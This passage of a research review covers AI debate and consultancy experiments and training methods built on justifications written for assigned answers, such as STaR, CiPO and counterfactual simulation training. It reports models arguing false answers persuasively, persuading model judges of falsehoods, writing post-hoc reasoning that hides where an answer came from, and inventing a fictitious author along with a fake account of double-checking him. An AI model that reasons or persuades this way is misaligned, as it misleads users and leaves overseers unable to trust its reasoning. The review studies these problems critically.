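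Newer models may be closer to that description. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped six questions that produced many concessions, but even on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false assignments. Human advisors in the same experiment conceded 6.4% of the time.

### How easily model judges are persuaded

A model judge is cheaper than a person and can read far more, but a well-written false argument can mislead it too, as Ni's experiment with Qwen showed. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and three small open models try to talk one another out of simple facts. One copy of GPT-4o convinced another of the false claim that the German writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, not Munich. Its message claimed a scholar's authority and cited a journal study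 of Roth's years in Paris.

Without advice on how to persuade, even the most successful model struggled to win more than half the time, and GPT-4o was by far the hardest to convince. Specific instructions made the persuaders more successful. For example, telling Llama 3.1 8B to use scarcity raised its success against another copy of itself by 15%. But when Ju and colleagues reworded the question, the listener gave the false answer clearly less often. Rewording the question is therefore a simple way to test whether an argument has really changed a judge's answer or only its response to one phrasing.

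These experiments measured only *F*, since every claim was false. A model that rejected every argument would have looked perfect but been useless as a judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026) discuss this problem for legal decisions in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Judges must be able to change their minds to give anyone a fair hearing, but a judge who always follows the better advocate is deciding on the advocate's skill instead of the case.

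Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. These cases have no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate a truth advantage. Instead, they gave each model judge the same facts with arguments from stronger and weaker advocates on either side, and measured how much the verdict depended on who argued each side. A user can do something similar by having a strong model argue for A and a weak one for B, then swapping them. If the judge always sides with the strong model, it is responding to the quality of the writing.

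Opposing arguments don't guarantee good judgment either. In the 2026 debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their views but weaker model judges did not. Khan and colleagues found that more capable judges were better at recognising the right argument, however strong the debaters were. They also found that the order and length of the arguments biased model judges, so they set strict word limits and had each debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

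### Whether to assign advocates at all

The case for assigned advocates is that they expose weak positions. An advocate of a false answer may contradict itself or give up, and an opponent can quote what the advocate left out. Judges caught errors in open debate that they accepted in open consultancy. People who read both sides also deferred less to a model when it was wrong.

The objection to assigning answers to models is that it creates persuasive errors that would not otherwise exist. The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments could answer the questions correctly when asked. When told to defend false answers, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when they defended true ones. A user who had simply asked the question would probably have got the right answer, without hearing a fluent case for the wrong one.

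I would put the dividing line at the accuracy of the model's own answer.

If the model is right more often than a judge who has heard both sides, the user is better off taking the model's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the model alone was slightly more accurate than its readers. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges that could read the story themselves scored 92.5%, higher than both the models and the people who judged debates. Debate is worth the extra effort when the user has reason to doubt the direct answer, for instance because the model repeats a known misconception or may have been trained to favour one side.

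A single assigned advocate is much harder to justify. The judge hears an unopposed case that is false half the time, and a better advocate makes matters worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier consultancies with human advocates, judges made many of their mistakes because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. This arrangement is necessary for researchers measuring *T* and *F*, but not for users looking for an answer.

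### What to tell the judge

Judges who don't know that an advisor was assigned its answers can keep accepting them even after learning that earlier ones were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some participants had an advisor that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the right answer after each conversation. They still accepted the advisor's answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. When asked why the advisor had been wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely. The second experiment showed that, without feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

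The earlier prompt about Greenland and the Congo already tells the judge that each writer had to defend an assigned answer. A fuller notice could add:

> We assigned the sides at random, and each writer would have argued for the other answer if we had asked. Exactly one of the two answers is correct. Neither writer saw the other's argument, and nobody has checked their facts.

Every sentence in the notice to the judge must describe the procedure accurately. If the candidate answers were sampled, both may be wrong, so the notice should state this and allow the verdict "neither". If a program has verified any quotations, the notice should identify which ones.

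It is less obvious whether to reveal which answer the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one who doesn't know which side the model favours, since that knowledge encourages confirmation bias. But it is also evidence. Suppose the model's direct answers are right 84% of the time, and a judge who is right 76% of the time prefers the other answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model was right is still

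(0.84 × 0.24) / (0.84 × 0.24 + 0.16 × 0.76) ≈ 62%.

The user can keep both advantages by getting the verdict first and combining it with the model's own answer afterwards.

None of these experiments compared judges who had read such a notice with judges who had not. A notice that made people distrust every advocate would lower *T* and *F* equally and leave the truth advantage unchanged. A useful notice would have to lower *F* by more than *T*, which anyone can test using questions with known answers.

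## Training on justifications written for a given answer

A developer can also train a model on arguments for assigned answers. Training changes the model's parameters, so the arguments keep affecting its answers after the conversation that produced them ends.

### Reasoning backward from the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no worked reasoning to train on, so they had the model write its own. Each round goes as follows:

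1. The model answers every training question and writes its reasoning first, following a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt marks the correct answer, and the model writes reasoning that reaches it. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. If that reasoning does end in the marked answer, the program deletes the mark from the question and adds the example to the training data.
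5. The researchers train the original model on everything kept, and the trained model starts the next round.

Rationalization is counterfactual prompting with an answer the developer knows is correct. Without rationalization, the model never trains on the questions it fails, and after some rounds of training it stops solving new ones.

The table shows accuracy for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

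| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. When the researchers left the worked examples out of the training text, it raised accuracy by nine points, from 60.9% to 69.9%. Rationalized examples made up only about a tenth of the final training data, and about half of the extra data compared with training without rationalization. The model wrote the other half without a hint, because by then it could solve more of the questions.

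The gain on GSM8K is about eight of 1,319 problems, and the version with rationalization also trained for ten more rounds. Hinted reasoning covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training set, about 37 problems, so even when given the answer, GPT-J could rarely write a solution that reached it.

The hints helped most with long addition. After one round with rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it improved on the next.

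### What the filter lets through

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls reasoning post-hoc when its steps rationalise a predetermined answer instead of reflecting how the model decided. Rationalization is designed to produce such reasoning. After the program deletes the mark that showed the model the answer, the example reads as if the model had started from the question and found the answer itself.

Training on justifications written for a given answer is harmless if the steps are valid. Mathematicians often find a proof by working back from the result, and students can still learn from the proof. But STaR checks only the final answer, and a model that has seen the answer can copy it after any reasoning.

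Bayes' rule shows what ought to happen. In STaR the reasoning *e* comes before the answer *a*, so

p(e | q, a) = p(e | q) × p(a | q, e) / p(a | q).

The factor p(a | q, e) is large only for reasoning that leads to the answer. A model that followed the formula exactly would respond to the hint with reasoning it might have used to solve the question without the hint. But nothing in the hinted prompt makes the model weight its reasoning by that factor.

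How much bad reasoning passes a filter that checks only the final answer depends on the task. On addition problems, wrong working almost always gave a wrong sum, although Zelikman and colleagues note that this was less true when the model had seen the answer. On multiple-choice questions, bad reasoning passes more easily even without a hint, because the model can guess correctly. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With five options, it guesses another 12% correctly, so 12 of every 52 examples kept, or 23%, contain reasoning that didn't find the answer. With two options, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues describe filtering out bad reasoning in such cases as an open problem.

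Their appendix includes examples of flawed reasoning with correct answers. In one, the question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. In some runs, the researchers left hints in part of the training data to preserve the model's ability to use them. The model apparently learned from this that the hinted answer was always right. When the question was where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but it answered "train station", the option marked by the hint.

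Training on bad reasoning can make a model worse. When the researchers sampled with greater randomness to solve more questions, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and its performance fell after training on them. On addition problems, the steps it wrote out became meaningless. Rationalization still raised accuracy, but the researchers did not measure how much of the hinted reasoning was sound.

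Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses, and training on hinted examples could strengthen this tendency. The problem can also spread through distillation, where one model learns from another's reasoning. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), distillation would benefit from fewer post-hoc explanations.

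### Training on false answers to remove true ones

Zelikman and colleagues assigned only correct answers, but Li, Chen and Ding (2026) assign false ones in *CiPO*, an unlearning method. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain information, which might be private or copyrighted. Unlearning is harder in reasoning models, because they can leave a fact out of the answer and still state it in their reasoning.

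The model being trained to forget generates its own training data from two prompts. The first contains a question, its true answer, and instructions to write a plausible wrong answer that changes all the facts, is no longer than the true answer and doesn't hint at it. The second contains the wrong answer, labeled "True Answer", and instructions to believe it and write short, confident reasoning that reaches it as if the model didn't already know it.

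In one example, the question is about the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The benchmark's answer is Wei-Jun Chen, a fictitious author, and the model replaces him with "Shun-Lin Kao". The reasoning describes recalling Kao's name, confirming his birth date and then double-checking the details. The model made Kao up, so the text contains both false claims about him and a false account of checking them.

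Training starts with a few passes over these false answers and their reasoning. After that, the researchers sample the current model's response to each question before every pass, and train the model to prefer the false version *y*⁺ to its own response *y*⁻. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = L_pref + αL_false + ωL_retain.

L_false is low when the model gives the false text a high probability, and L_retain is low when it still answers the questions it should remember. Both weights are 1. The preference term is

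L_pref = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | q) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | q) − γ ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, |y| is a response's length in tokens and β sets the scale. The term shrinks as the false version's average log-probability per token rises above that of the model's own response, with γ as the target margin.

The researchers tested the method on 260 questions that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could answer about public figures. The model was supposed to forget the answers to half of them and retain the rest. GPT-4o graded the model's answers and scored how much of the fact to be forgotten remained in its reasoning, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

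| Method | Facts to forget: still answered correctly | Facts to forget: leak in the reasoning | Facts to retain: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
| "I don't know" replaces the answer | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| "I don't know" replaces reasoning and answer | 26.4% | 0.25 | 39.3% |
| R²MU, which scrambles internal representations | 34.9% | 0.45 | 70.4% |
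| CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

CiPO best balances forgetting and retention, because the models that learned to say "I don't know" also said it about facts they should have kept. But the abstract's claim of "completely removing" the knowledge is wrong, because in the paper's own results the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answer to nearly a third of the questions. The figure for a second model was similar, at 34.1%.

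In a test on the fictitious authors, training on the false reasoning alone caused almost no forgetting in the first stage, before the preference term was added. Replacing the fresh samples with fixed ones also weakened the forgetting considerably.

Li, Chen and Ding prefer false answers to refusals partly because a consistent refusal can reveal which facts someone removed. This concern is reasonable, but a confident falsehood about a real person may be worse than a refusal. Their scores measure how often the model still gives the true answer, but don't measure the harm a false one might do.

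### Challenging a step instead of assigning an answer

Parab (2026) proposes a training method in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* in which a model questions its own reasoning, with no answer fixed in advance. The model solves a mathematics problem, then reads its solution labeled as another model's. It has to find the earliest step likely to be wrong, ask "What if this step is wrong?", and solve the problem again.

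Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and another 0.7 if it corrects a wrong first attempt. It loses a small amount for changing the problem or producing incoherent text. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the first attempt is wrong, one challenge leads to the right answer and another doesn't. The rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, with an average of 0.57, so the corrected solution is 1.13 above average and the other two are 0.57 below it.

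A challenge may leave the answer unchanged, so the model doesn't have to defend a conclusion it would reject. The model can still invent an error, and Parab reports that small models sometimes do. The method also needs the correct answers to compute its reward, although the paper calls it "verifier-free".

The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary chains of thought, but the gains in the results tables, all on GSM8K, run from 0.18 to 2.7 points. The largest was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which went from about 33% to 36%. The smallest, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, amounts to about two more questions answered correctly. The paper describes its baseline in one place as having no reinforcement learning and in another as having the same training without the challenges. If the first description is right, some of the gain may come from the extra training.

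### Training reasoning to mention its cue

STaR and CiPO both produce text that hides where the answer came from. Hase and Potts instead train models to reveal where their answers came from, using a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. It uses the prediction test from the section on invented justifications as a training signal.

In that test, a second model reads reasoning that the first model wrote with a cue in the prompt, and predicts the answer the first model would give without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning. When the cue had changed the first model's answer, the rewrite must argue for the answer given without the cue, then give the cue as the reason for switching. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write reasoning that leads the second model to the correct prediction.

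Write *e*⁺ for reasoning that passes and *e*⁻ for reasoning that fails. Leaving out a small constant, the loss is

L = −R log p(e⁺, a | q) − 0.4R log(1 − p(e⁻, a | q)).

The first term makes the revealing text more likely, and the second makes the misleading text less likely. The weight *R* is larger for examples where the reasoning changed whether the prediction succeeded.

The rewritten reasoning is also post-hoc, since the copy has both answers before it starts. It differs from STaR's hinted reasoning in its filter, which compares the text with what the model did on another question and does not check whether the answer was right. In one example, a model concludes that a man is guilty of arson for one reason, then says it will defer to the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky, who supposedly favours another. The final answer is still wrong, but a reader can see why the model gave it.

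Hase and Potts score the result by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that the second model flags and the share of other answers that it does not flag, so a model that never flagged anything would score zero. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the share of cue-driven answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions were far less effective than training. For the largest Qwen3 model, describing the test in the prompt added about 11 points, while training added about 36.

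In one cue that is close to counterfactual prompting, a user says their boss will fire them unless they can explain a problem by the afternoon, states what the answer is "supposed to be", and begs for the reasoning. The researchers kept this cue and five others out of training. Across these six, the largest Qwen3 model's score rose from 35% to 70%, so the model had learned more than to mention the cues it trained on.

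The method has limits. With cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, predictions improved only from 53% to 57%, even though the model trained on such cues. When the second question differed in content instead of lacking a cue, predictions improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers instead of better reasoning. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other. The cues are also artificial, and training usually lowered the models' accuracy by one or two points.

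A model can mention a cue and still follow it, so it makes sense to measure the two separately. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models on arithmetic problems that include a professor's guess, which is right 75% of the time. It measures how often the reasoning contains the guess and how often the model adopts a wrong one.

### Choices in building the data

A developer first has to decide which justifications to keep. Keeping those that reach the correct answer is easy, and it works fairly well where wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer, as in addition. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) starts from the same filter in its plan for teaching models broader reasoning strategies. For questions with few options, the developer should check the steps too.

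One way to filter the examples is to remove the conclusion from each justification, as in the earlier check, and keep the example only if a fresh copy of the model reaches the answer from the remaining reasoning without the hint. This should reject the case where the reasoning pointed to "airport" but the model answered "train station". False facts still need a separate check. Zelikman and colleagues didn't try such a filter, so its effect on the trained model is unknown.

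The same issue comes up in reinforcement learning, since STaR's filter amounts to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of two model families that differed only in their later training and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. It identifies reward design as a significant cause.

Whether to keep the hint in the training prompt depends on how the model will be used. If users will ask it plain questions, the hint has to be removed, or the model may learn to depend on one. The reasoning steps then especially need to lead to the answer by themselves. If the model is meant to argue for assigned answers, as an advocate in a debate does, the prompt should include the assignment so that the example describes the task accurately. A dataset can contain both kinds of example, as long as the hinted ones don't teach the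 model to trust any answer marked in the prompt. Including some wrong hints, with reasoning that rejects them, might prevent that.

Finally, each example should have a record of whether the model reasoned freely, wrote toward a supplied answer or rewrote an earlier text, and whether any supplied answer was true. The record can stay outside the training text, so adding it takes almost no effort. It lets a developer train one model with the hinted examples and one without, and measure the effect of those examples. It also helps prevent people from mistaking invented justifications for real ones. The story of Shun-Lin Kao has the same form as honest reasoning, down to the double-checking, so anyone who found it in an unlabelled file could train a model on it as fact.
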